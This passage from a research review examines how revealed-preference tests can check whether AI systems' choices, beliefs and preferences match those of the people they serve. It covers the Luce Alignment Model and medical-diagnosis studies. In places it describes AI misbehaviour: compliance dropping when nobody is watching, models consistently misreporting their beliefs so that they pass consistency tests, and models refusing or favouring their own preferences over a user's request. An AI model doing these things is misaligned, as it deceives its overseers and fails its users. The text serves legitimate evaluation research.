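The researchers also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's decisions closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' decisions further from it. Writing an objective into the instructions therefore does not guarantee that a model's choices will follow it, at least when the objective is a list of 16 abstract values.

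### Whether measured preferences predict later behavior

The persistence claim needs evidence that preferences measured in one setting carry over to another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how much five leading models favoured various entities, using two methods that gave closely matching results. They then tested whether these preferences affected the models' behaviour in other tasks, without instructing the models to act on them.

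All five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused more often when a user asked for advice about donating to an entity they liked less. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, however, two models were slightly more accurate when the task involved an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. On complex agentic tasks, there was no evidence that preferences affected performance.

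*Value Leakage* (2026) did find an effect in an agentic task. When the work led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Both results can be true because persistence and performance are different measures. A model may give up sooner on some tasks without doing visibly worse on the ones it finishes, and an evaluator who records only success rates could miss this.

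Preferences can also fail to carry over to strategic situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers on standard tests of social preferences with their choices in games. The answers implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the choices did. Every model's test answers implied strong concern for the environment, but the estimates from the games were substantially lower. An evaluator who certified these models from the tests alone would have overestimated how much weight they give to others in the games.

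Preferences therefore seem to carry over to behavior most strongly when the new task resembles the original questions, as giving advice does. This gives the persistence claim limited support, and only for whatever preferences the models happen to have. An evaluator would still need to show that the intended preferences carry over.

### Using the axioms in training

Andrews proposes training a model by generating budget problems, collecting its choices, calculating their CCEI and penalizing the model by 1 minus that score. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the choices are with one another. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for problems on which the first is likely to choose inconsistently. He proposes similar penalties for probability estimates and for choices under uncertainty, but reports no experiments.

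Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that such a penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, that developers would have to decide how heavily to weight it, and that the CCEI is sensitive to the design of the test. They instead built GARP into the training data. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers with 50 purchases each, drawing each purchase at random and keeping it only if it and the shopper's earlier purchases together satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, every shopper's record fits some objective, although the researchers didn't have to specify one.

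They used these records to train Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, and tested it on the experiment described earlier in which 154 people each made 50 choices. Given a person's first 35 choices, the trained model predicted the next one with 31% less error than the original model. Over the next five to 15 choices, its error was 17–18% lower. The predictions improved even though most of these people violated GARP. The result shows that consistent examples can help a model forecast human choices, but Chronos-2 made no choices of its own, so the result doesn't show that such examples make a model's own choices more consistent.

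Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to make choices that followed a formula for the value of a portfolio, with risk aversion set to a chosen level. They did this for a nearly risk-neutral target and a more cautious one, and the model's choices closely matched both. In this narrow setting, they could test directly whether the model followed the intended objective because they had specified it in advance.

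Training on consistency alone gives no such control. The assistant that placed the contradictory orders (2,4) and (4,2) could avoid the penalty either by learning to split its money equally, as the household with objective √(*vm*) wants, or by learning to buy only vegetables, which would lower its efficiency for that household from 80% to zero.

### What a pass means after such training

Afriat's theorem doesn't depend on why choices are consistent, so if a model trained on similar problems passes the test, some objective still fits its choices there. But its pass is weaker evidence about how it will choose elsewhere. Suppose half of all models are consistent outside the test, and that before such training 95% of these models pass and 10% of the others do. A pass then raises the chance that a model is consistent elsewhere from 50% to about 90%. If training raises the two pass rates to 99%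 and 90% without affecting choices outside the test, a pass raises that chance only to about 52%.

Training may also improve choices outside the test. Andrews cites work in which models trained to update their beliefs correctly also did better on new tasks, but it is not known whether the same would happen with preferences. An evaluator can test this by keeping some domains and formats out of training. The GPT-3.5 experiment suggests starting with the format, because a model that had learned only to handle "1 point = X units" could still fail when the same prices are stated the other way round. The evaluator should also check whether the model has adopted a trivial rule, such as spending everything on the first good, which passes every consistency test.

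### Consistency and capability

The evidence that more capable models are more consistent is fairly good but not uniform. Mazeika and colleagues found this trend in stated preferences, and Wang and colleagues found it in choices between real tasks, but Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from size. Reasoning before answering may explain part of the trend. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with professional tasks, models that reasoned showed, on average, about a quarter as much position bias as models that didn't. Andrews also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, in which models violated the axioms of expected utility less when they reasoned for longer.

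The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones, so any claim about current models is an extrapolation. Such extrapolation is risky because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of these tests vary with the prompt, the subject and the model version. Developers should rerun the tests when they update a model.

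Evidence about intended objectives is much scarcer. Apart from Buchanan and Foster's training experiment, these studies mostly compare a model's choices with random choices, its own other answers or the choices of people in general. Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly simple experiment in which they give a model a written objective and let it spend real money at varying prices. They would then calculate how much of the budget it wastes by that objective, using several wordings and price formats for each problem.

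## Comparing an AI's choices with those of the person it serves

Most households couldn't write down a formula for what they want to eat, but they can choose for themselves, and an evaluator can compare their choices with the assistant's. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) proposes the Luce Alignment Model for this comparison.

The model assumes that the principal follows the Luce rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to its weight. The principal's weights are *u*. The AI has weights of its own, *v*, which describe how it would choose if it served nobody. (In this section, *v* no longer stands for vegetables.) On each occasion, the AI follows the principal's rule with probability α and its own rule otherwise. It therefore chooses option *x* from menu *S* with probability

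α · *u*(*x*)/*u*(*S*) + (1 − α) · *v*(*x*)/*v*(*S*),

where *u*(*S*) and *v*(*S*) are the total weights of everything on the menu.

### Alignment and compliance

Suleymanov calls an AI aligned if *v* is close to *u*, apart from scale, and compliant if α is close to 1. This sense of "aligned" is narrower than the alignment claim, which concerns the choices the AI makes. An AI can satisfy the household perfectly by being either aligned or compliant.

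Suppose the household gives soup a weight of 4, salad 2 and curry 1. One assistant has the same weights and a compliance rate of 50%, which makes no difference because its own weights and the household's lead to the same choices. Another has the reverse weights, 1, 2 and 4, but always complies. From the full menu, both choose soup 57% of the time, salad 29% and curry 14%, and their rates also match on every other menu. But if compliance fell to zero, perhaps after an update or because nobody was watching, the first assistant would choose as before, while the second would choose curry 57% of the time.

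Suleymanov argues that even a small fall in compliance can do a lot of harm if the AI's weights are very different from the principal's. But a fall of one percentage point changes at most one choice in a hundred, so the harm is large only if a single choice can do serious harm, such as serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them.

There is some evidence that language models have something like *v*. In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then separately asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. A compliant model would pick each activity half the time. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the ones they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could use to randomize. This shows which activities a model favors, but not how often it complies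 with the request. If a model picks hiking over chess 60% of the time, it could be always ignoring the request and picking by its own preference, or it could be complying half the time and picking hiking 70% of the time otherwise.

### When the evaluator sees both sets of choices

The evaluator needs menus of different sizes to separate the two. Suppose the assistant with weights 1, 2 and 4 follows the household half the time.

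| Menu | Household | Assistant's own rule | Assistant's actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Soup, salad, curry | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 5/14, 4/14, 5/14 |

The assistant chooses soup and salad equally often when they are the only dishes, but in a ratio of 5 to 4 when curry is also available. A single Luce rule can't produce this change, because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but a mixture of the assistant's own rule and the household's can. The assistant often picks curry when it follows its own rule, so when curry is available, most of its choices of soup or salad come from occasions when it follows the household's rule, which favors soup.

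The evaluator can recover the whole model in three steps. The household picks soup twice as often as salad and four times as often as curry, and these ratios give its weights directly.

In the second step, the evaluator finds α by testing guesses. For each guess, the evaluator multiplies the household's probabilities by the guess and subtracts the results from the assistant's probabilities. If the guess is right, the remainders come only from the assistant's own rule and must satisfy IIA. With a guess of 1/4, the remainders for soup and salad are 1/3 and 5/12 on the small menu but equal on the large one. Their ratio changes, so the guess is wrong. With a guess of 1/2, the remainders are 1/6 and 1/3 on the small menu, and 1/14 and 2/14 on the large one. The ratio is 1 to 2 on both menus, so α is 1/2.

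There is also a formula that avoids guessing. For two choice rules ρ and σ, two options *x* and *y*, and two menus *S* and *T* that contain both options, let

*D*(ρ,σ) = ρ(*x*,*S*)σ(*y*,*T*) − ρ(*y*,*S*)σ(*x*,*T*),

where ρ(*x*,*S*) is the probability that rule ρ chooses *x* from *S*. If *A* is the assistant's observed rule and *H* the household's, then

α = *D*(*A*,*A*) / [*D*(*A*,*H*) + *D*(*H*,*A*)].

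In the example, this is 1/28 divided by 1/14, which is again 1/2.

The third step is to calculate the assistant's weights from the remainders. On the large menu, the remainders for soup, salad and curry are 1/14, 2/14 and 4/14, so the weights are 1, 2 and 4.

The assistant chooses soup and curry equally often whether or not salad is available, so the formula gives zero divided by zero for that pair, and the comparison tells us nothing. If the assistant's choices match the household's on every menu, no comparison can distinguish alignment from compliance. If its choices differ from the household's but satisfy IIA, the assistant never complies.

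The method also needs a lot of data. In the example, even if the evaluator knows the household's weights exactly, 1,000 runs on each menu give a 95% confidence interval for α of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. No household will choose from the same menu 1,000 times. Suleymanov suggests that researchers could generate the principal's choices artificially, which would also remove any errors in them, but the result would describe how the AI serves an artificial principal.

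### When the evaluator sees only the AI's choices

Once a household has handed over its decisions, it may have no choices of its own to compare with the assistant's. The evaluator then can't tell which weights belong to whom, because swapping *u* with *v* and α with 1 − α gives the same probabilities on every menu. If the record satisfies IIA, the evaluator also can't tell whether the assistant shares the household's preferences, defers to them completely or ignores them completely.

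With only three options, the evaluator may be unable to find the two sets of weights. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that three options are not always enough to identify a mixture of two Luce rules. For example, suppose one assistant follows weights of 1, 1 and 1 for soup, salad and curry half the time, and weights of 4, 1 and 1 the other half. Another follows weights of 1, 2 and 2 5/24 of the time, and weights of 11, 4 and 4 the rest of the time. Both choose soup 65% of the time when it is offered with one other dish and 50% of the time from the full menu, and both choose salad and curry equally often when both are offered. But only the second assistant has a rule that ranks soup last, and that rule could be the household's.

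With three options, the evaluator has five independent frequencies to solve for five unknowns (α and two relative weights for each rule), and such equations can have several solutions. With four options, the evaluator has 17 independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

Suleymanov shows how to solve the case with four options. Suppose the household's weights for soup, salad, curry and pasta are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the assistant's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and α is 3/4. The evaluator guesses a number *k* and assumes that one of the rules chooses salad *k* times as often as soup. For every menu with both dishes, the evaluator then multiplies the observed probability of soup by *k* and subtracts the observed probability of salad.

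If *k* is 2, the household's contribution cancels out. The remainder comes from the assistant's own rule and is inversely proportional to the total weight that rule gives the menu, so the reciprocals of the remainders must add up as total weights do. These reciprocals are 8 for the full menu, 6 for soup and salad alone, 22/3 for soup, salad and curry, and 20/3 for soup, salad and pasta. The first two menus together contain the same dishes as the last two, counting repeats, so the two pairs of reciprocals should have the same sum, and both sum to 14. If *k* is 1, the sums are about −28.5 and −26.4, so that guess is wrong. The check needs two dishes besides soup and salad, so this method requires four options.

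Three values of *k* pass the check for salad: 2, 0.8 and a false solution of about 1.34. Each pair of values implies a compliance rate, and the evaluator keeps the pair whose rate also fits curry and pasta. Only 3/4 fits all three dishes, or 1/4 if the labels are swapped. The same rate shows which weights belong together. (This last step fails if α is exactly 1/2, but the frequencies on other menus can usually settle the matter.)

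These results are generic, meaning they can fail for some exact combinations of weights, but a random combination has zero probability of being one of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that menus of three are enough if there are at least four options overall, and that pairs are enough if there are at least five. Their results assume that the evaluator knows the exact probabilities. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020) gives a method for estimating the weights from a finite sample when α is known. Under some further assumptions, the number of runs it needs grows with the cube of the number of options, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

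Without labels, the evaluator still knows how much the two rules differ and that one of them governs three quarters of the choices. It matters a great deal to the household whether that rule is its own. A few of the household's own choices would probably be enough to tell. One rule picks pasta over soup five times in six and the other one time in six, so each time the household picks pasta over soup, the odds that the first rule is the household's rise fivefold.

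### Does the AI comply equally on every menu?

The model assumes that α is the same on all menus. Suppose the assistant in the three-dish example follows the household 60% of the time when it chooses between two dishes, but only 50% of the time when it chooses among all three. The formula then gives a compliance rate of 33% for soup and salad, 67% for salad and curry, and 100% for soup and curry. An evaluator who made only the first comparison would get a believable figure that is lower than either true rate.

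Suleymanov proves that the two sets of choices fit the model if and only if they meet five conditions, one of which implies that every informative comparison gives the same α. If the comparisons give different values, then, one of the model's assumptions is false. Evaluators should therefore report α for several pairs of dishes, with confidence intervals, instead of a single figure.

An AI's compliance probably varies from one choice to another. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares models told to mirror a user's views on policy with models told to consider the user's long-term interests. On issues where experts don't clearly agree, predictions based on long-term interests often reflected the model's own default positions. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that models' preferences for particular sources can completely outweigh the content they are choosing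 between. These preferences depend on the model, the task and how the source is presented, and simple instructions often fail to remove them. An assistant might therefore follow the household when the menu lists unbranded vegetables, but not when it includes a familiar brand.

The model also assumes that the AI's own rule satisfies IIA, so any violation is due to a conflict with the principal. But Buchanan and Foster found IIA violations when they measured AI models' innate preferences between portfolios. An assistant can also violate IIA while trying to do exactly what the household wants, as in the earlier example with two brands of soup. Before interpreting a violation as misalignment, an evaluator should test the AI on the same menus without a principal.

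### When the AI doesn't know what the person wants

An assistant may also fail because the household hasn't made its preferences clear. The Luce Alignment Model excludes this case because it assumes the AI knows *u* whenever it complies. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences settle a decision from cases where they don't. If an assistant guesses when they don't, the evaluator may mistake the guess for a preference.

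Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people communicate their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. Their analysis covers 267 American adults. Each made 13 choices between two lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar problems, and then made 13 new choices themselves. A bonus depended on one decision, made by either the participant or the AI, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions. The researchers measured how often the AI, Claude Opus 4.5, made the same choice as the person in the new problems.

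| What the AI knew about the person | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and written instructions is only three percentage points, but it is statistically significant. Two of the harder choices were enough to match the written instructions. Instructions written by Claude did about as well as the choices, so Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. But Claude wrote far more, averaging 1,546 characters to the participants' 239, so some of the gap may reflect effort.

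The advantage of using choices was largest for people who often departed from expected utility, for example by preferring a sure payment to a gamble but switching to the gamble when the chances of both were cut by the same proportion. Among people who showed none of these patterns, the two methods did not differ significantly.

People were poor at judging which method suited them. When they had to choose between two methods that were not equally accurate, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than chance.

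These results matter for tests against a stated objective, because an assistant that serves the household well may fail such a test if the household describes its preferences badly. But agreement with a person's choices can mislead too, because an AI that knew nothing about the person still agreed 65% of the time. Given all 13 choices, the AI agreed on 99% of the new easy questions, where one lottery was usually much better for anyone, but on only about 70% of the other new questions. Evaluators should therefore concentrate on questions where the person is likely to choose differently from most people.

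When the AI had both written instructions and the person's past choices, and the two favored different options, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. An evaluator who estimated *u* from the person's choices would count Claude as non-compliant when it followed the instructions.

### When matching recommendations imply matching preferences

An AI can also know what the person wants but misread the menu, as in the model by Kops and Tsakas. Their basic assumption is monotonicity, which means that if one menu contains another, the AI's reading of the larger menu contains its reading of the smaller one.

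Under this assumption, the AI reveals a preference only when its recommendation changes as the menu grows. If it recommends salad from a small menu and soup after more items are added, it must have considered salad both times, so it ranks soup above salad. Kops and Tsakas prove that a complete set of recommendations fits their model if and only if these revealed preferences contain no cycles.

Recommendations can look right even when the AI's ranking is wrong. Suppose a household ranks soup first, salad second and curry last. The assistant ranks curry first, then soup, then salad, but it misreads "curry" as another name for salad. It therefore makes the right recommendation from every menu with at least two dishes. It errs only when curry is the only dish, in which case it recommends salad. If the developers correct the misreading without checking the ranking, the assistant will start recommending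 curry, the household's least favourite dish.

A stronger condition, double monotonicity, makes the AI's ranking identifiable. It requires that the AI's reading of one menu contains its reading of another only if the first menu really contains the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that the AI can then make only one kind of mistake, consistently swapping the names of options. Its choices from single-option menus show how it has swapped them, and its choices from larger menus then show its ranking.

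An AI with the right ranking can still give bad advice if it mixes up the names of the options. Suppose the assistant ranks the dishes exactly as the household does, but reads soup as salad, salad as curry and curry as soup. When asked to choose between soup and salad, it reads the options as salad and curry, so it recommends salad. When asked to choose between salad and curry, it recommends soup, which isn't one of the options.

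To rule this out, Kops and Tsakas add the condition that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing. Together with double monotonicity, this implies that the AI reads every menu correctly. They prove that an AI's recommendations fit this version of the model if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom on every possible menu. In that case, the recommendations match the household's preferences on every menu if the AI's ranking is the same as the household's.

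If an evaluator can assume that the AI meets these conditions, nine questions are enough to check whether it ranks ten dishes as the household does. Each question asks the AI to choose between two dishes that are next to each other in the household's ranking. Without that assumption, the evaluator would have to check all 1,023 menus.

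## Separating what an AI wants from what it believes

An AI can correctly identify its options and still be wrong about what each will lead to. This hardly mattered in the grocery example, because the assistant knew what it was buying. But suppose a hospital uses an AI to decide which patients to treat for an illness, and the AI treats a patient whose true risk of being ill is 20%. It may have done so because it gives much more weight to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding a false alarm, or because it wrongly believes the patient is probably ill.

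Let c_FN be the cost, by the AI's objective, of a false negative (leaving an ill patient untreated), and c_FP the cost of a false positive (treating a healthy one). Correct decisions cost nothing. If the AI believes that the patient is ill with probability *p*, it expects a cost of (1 − *p*)c_FP from treating and *p* c_FN from not treating. It therefore treats when *p* c_FN is at least (1 − *p*)c_FP, which we can rearrange as

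*p* ≥ c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If the AI knows the risk is 20%, this threshold must be 20% or lower, so the AI must weigh a missed illness at least four times as heavily as a false alarm (c_FN ≥ 4c_FP). If it weighs the two errors equally, the threshold is 50%, so it must believe the risk is at least 50%. It could also weigh a missed illness twice as heavily as a false alarm and believe the risk is at least a third.

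Observing more patients doesn't settle the matter, because AIs with different values and beliefs can make the same decision for every patient. Suppose the AI treats only patients whose true risk is 20% or more. An AI with accurate beliefs would do this if it considered a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. So would an AI that weighs the two errors equally but overestimates the odds of illness fourfold, believing the risk is 31% when it is 10% and 50% when it is 20%.

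If the hospital wants a ratio of 4, both AIs currently make exactly the choices it wants. But the second does so only because two mistakes cancel out. If the developers improve its risk estimates, it will stop treating patients with risks between 20% and 50%. Caplin (2025) argues in *Data Engineering for Cognitive Economics* that standard choice data can't separate preferences from beliefs, and that economists need to collect new kinds of data.

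### Recording the truth along with the choice

One such kind of data records what was true each time the agent chose. Suppose the hospital later learns which of 100 patients were ill:

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 15 | 5 |
| Healthy | 20 | 60 |

The hospital can check whether a cruder policy would have done better without knowing what the AI noticed about each patient. If the AI had left all 35 treated patients untreated, it would have avoided 20 false positives and added 15 false negatives. This is no improvement if 15c_FN ≥ 20c_FP, meaning the cost ratio c_FN/c_FP is at least 4/3. If it had treated all 65 untreated patients, it would have avoided five false negatives and added 60 false positives, which is no improvement if the ratio is at most 12. The record therefore fits any ratio from 4/3 to 12. If the hospital wants a ratio of 20, the AI has failed, since its decisions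 cost 120c_FP and treating everyone would have cost 80c_FP.

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, proved that this kind of comparison captures everything such data can show about whether an agent maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly. Their condition, called "no improving action switches", requires that the agent could not have improved its overall results by replacing any action it took with the same alternative every time.

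Some records fail it for every pair of positive costs. If the AI had treated only five of the 20 ill patients but 40 of the 80 healthy ones, the first comparison would require a ratio of at least 8 and the second a ratio of at most 2.7. (An AI that wanted to make errors could still fit this record, so the test needs the assumption that errors are bad.)

The condition is also compatible with some behavior that looks inconsistent. Suppose an assistant chooses between soup and salad, and each is equally likely to come first on the menu. It picks the first dish 90% of the time when that dish is soup and 70% of the time when it is salad, so it seems to prefer soup on one menu and salad on the other. But its choice is soup 56% of the time when it picks the first dish and 75% of the time when it picks the second. In both cases, always switching to the other dish would get it less soup. These choices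 are consistent with an assistant that prefers soup but often fails to notice which dish is which.

In the working-paper version, Caplin and Martin (2011) warn that any behavior can be rationalized by some distorted perception of reality. They exclude such distortions by assuming that the agent understands how its perceptions relate to the results of its actions. In the hospital example, whatever signs lead the AI to treat a patient, it must know how often patients with those signs are ill. The AI that overestimates the odds fourfold breaks this assumption. The test would wrongly conclude that it cares more about missed illness, because its record looks exactly like that of the AI with accurate beliefs. The method can therefore attribute the record to what the AI wants only by assuming that the AI's beliefs are not distorted.

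### Mistakes that save effort

An AI may also make mistakes because finding the right answer takes effort. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) develops a test for agents that weigh the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it. The test keeps Caplin and Martin's condition and also requires that reallocating the agent's attention among its decision problems would not improve the total result.

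Suppose the AI works in two clinics with 100 patients each, half of them ill. Each error causes a loss of 1 in the first clinic and 5 in the second, and false positives and false negatives are equally common. The table compares the total loss from the AI's errors with the total if it had swapped its levels of care between the clinics.

| Errors in first clinic | Errors in second clinic | Total cost | Total cost after swap | Fits costly attention? |
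|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 105 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | 105 | 45 | No |

In the first row, the AI could have avoided 15 more errors in the first clinic by working as carefully as it did in the second. It could still be behaving optimally if the attention cost of the extra care is equivalent to between 15 and 75 errors, because the care is then worth taking only in the second clinic. No attention cost can explain the third row, because swapping the levels of care between the clinics would have avoided 60 errors with the same total effort. With more clinics, the condition also requires that the AI could not have done better by rotating levels of care among three or more of them, much as GARP rules out longer cycles of preference.

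This test again depends on knowing the objective. The third row would make sense if the AI cared more about patients in the first clinic. A hospital that intends the stakes in the table can conclude that the AI doesn't minimize the intended costs plus any fixed cost of attention, but it can't tell whether the problem is the AI's priorities or its use of attention.

### A network with a known objective

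The developers of a machine-learning system choose the loss function that training is supposed to minimize, so they can test learning and choice without inferring the objective. Caplin, Martin and Marx did this in *Modeling Machine Learning* (2025) with CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for disease in chest X-rays. They trained it to detect pneumonia, using a collection of 112,120 images of which about 1.3% showed the disease, and varied how heavily the loss function weighted the pneumonia images.

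The network gives each image a confidence score between 0 and 1. If pneumonia has weight β, other images have weight 1 − β, and the network's belief is γ, the score that minimizes its expected loss is

βγ/(1 − β − γ + 2βγ).

If the weights are equal, the network should report the probability it believes. But with a β of 0.99, close to what the developers of an earlier version used, a network that believes the risk is 1% should report 50%. Its confidence scores then reflect both its beliefs and the training objective, so a doctor who reads them as probabilities will be badly misled.

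Caplin and colleagues found that the actual scores closely followed this formula. Replacing one score with another throughout would therefore not have reduced the loss, so the network passed Caplin and Martin's test. It failed a stricter test, which assumes that training picks the best of a fixed set of feasible ways to learn. For every loss function in the experiment, a network trained with a lower weight on pneumonia did better than the network trained on that loss function, once the first network's scores were adjusted to suit that loss function's weights. Developers therefore can't assume that training directly on the intended objective is the best way to achieve it.

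The results did satisfy Caplin and Dean's condition, so the network learned as if some kinds of information were costly to acquire. Caplin and colleagues call these costs pseudo-costs, and they need not correspond to computing time or anything else in the machine. Since the evaluator can choose any pseudo-costs that make the data fit, passing this test is weaker evidence than passing the stricter one would have been.

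### Asking language models for their beliefs

Nobody specifies how bad each kind of medical error is when training a general-purpose language model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore inferred this from models' stated beliefs and decisions. Each model read a description of a patient and gave the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers fitted penalties for false positives, false negatives and deferrals to these decisions, using a version of the Luce rule.

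A model that can defer has two probability thresholds. If the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.4 for a deferral, the model should rule out the condition when its probability is below 10%, diagnose it above 60% and defer in between. The evaluator can infer the ratios between the losses from these thresholds, but only if the model acted on the probabilities it reported.

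The four tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. They measured consistency as the share of decisions that minimized expected cost, given the model's probabilities and a set of costs. The first column below uses the costs the model suggested for the task, and the others use costs fitted to its decisions under each type of prompt.

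| Model | Model's suggested costs | Ordinary prompt | Prompt states true probability | Prompt states model's own probability | Prompt states costs to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% | 100% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% | 85% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

With the ordinary prompt, the fitted costs explained between 61% and 82% of decisions. Some of this consistency may be trivial. Yamin and colleagues report that models almost always deferred in some settings, and a very low cost of deferral explains those deferrals perfectly, even if the model ignored the risk. The highest score with the ordinary prompt, 98.6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, would therefore be more informative if we knew how often the model gave its most common answer.

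All the models suggested a higher cost for false negatives, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly. But the prompt asked what the costs should be in a clinical decision support system, not which costs the model was using, and a doctor might also recommend more caution than they practice. Whatever the reason for the gap, a hospital that used the suggested costs to predict the models' decisions would have predicted them badly.

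Telling the models which costs to use worked only partly. The fitted ratios usually moved toward the requested ones, but some stopped short and others overshot. The ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and a larger share for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to be approximately on target, with a fitted ratio between 80% and 120% of the way from its original value to the requested one.

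The fitted costs were still useful for prediction. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model's losses would fall if it kept its beliefs but adopted the requested costs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs fitted to the model's new decisions. Most of the prediction error therefore came from models not fully adopting the requested costs.

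The method did much worse at predicting what happened when the prompt stated the patient's true probability. If a model's beliefs and costs are separate, giving it better probabilities should change only its beliefs. But predictions that held costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.75 for predictions that let costs change too. Stating the probability made models act as if deferral had become more costly relative to errors.

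Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' effective preferences, but inaccurate reports of belief could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a model considers a missed case and an unnecessary treatment equally bad, and it reports a 20% risk but acts as if the risk were 50%. If it treats, an evaluator who relies on the reported 20% infers that the model considers a missed case at least 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. When the prompt states that the risk is 20%, the model stops treating, and the evaluator infers a ratio below 4. The model's preferences seem to have changed, although only its belief did.

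### Whether the reported belief drives the choice

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) offers two tests of whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. The first checks whether the report includes everything the model knows about the outcome. Suppose an AI reports a 20% risk of illness for each patient in a group. If 30% of the patients it treats turn out to be ill, but only 10% of those it doesn't treat, then its decisions contain information that its reports leave out. The second test checks whether decisions shift toward treatment as the reported probability rises.

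Neither test requires the evaluator to know the AI's costs. Yamin and colleagues prove that reports pass both tests if and only if some nearly rational agent could hold the reported beliefs and act as the AI does. "Nearly rational" here covers agents that choose with some randomness, including those that follow the Luce rule. On the medical tasks, the models' reports left out some information that their decisions revealed, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

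However, an AI that misreports its beliefs consistently can pass both tests. If it always acts on odds four times as high as it reports, it still treats more often as its reported odds rise, and its reports still contain everything it knows. The same record could come from an honest agent that weighs a missed case four times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment, or from a misreporting agent that weighs both errors equally.

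For the same reason, the robustness checks in the study of fitted costs are only partly reassuring. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5% under the ordinary prompt, and averaging five reports changed it by less than 2%. These checks address random error, but if a model always understates the odds fourfold, averaging five reports won't remove that error, and the fitted ratio will still be wrong.

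An evaluator can try to fix the objective and infer the belief instead. Suppose the hospital instructs the AI to treat a patient only when the risk is above 30%. The evaluator can then infer from the AI's choice whether it believes the risk is above that threshold. This works if the AI follows the instruction, but it may not, since models adopted the costs in their prompts imperfectly.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) included instructions of this kind in a broader test. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments turned out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Some of the decision questions described the same threshold in different ways. For example, acting above a probability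 of 33% is equivalent to counting a false negative as twice as bad as a false positive, or to accepting a bet at 2:1 odds.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could explain all 16 answers. They inferred this number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for these models remained accurate for a threshold description or an area that had not been used to fit the method. Less capable models' answers were much harder to predict.

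Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred beliefs, especially for capable models. This makes a large hidden distortion less plausible in those models, since it would have to affect bets and instructed thresholds in the same way as stated probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also reports that models decided whether to attempt tasks in an approximately rational way, given their stated chances of success. That analysis required only that the model prefer more money to less, so it allowed for many attitudes to risk.

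Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. A probability that a model honestly reports in a separate conversation may therefore differ from the one it reaches while making the decision.

### Choices after the environment changes

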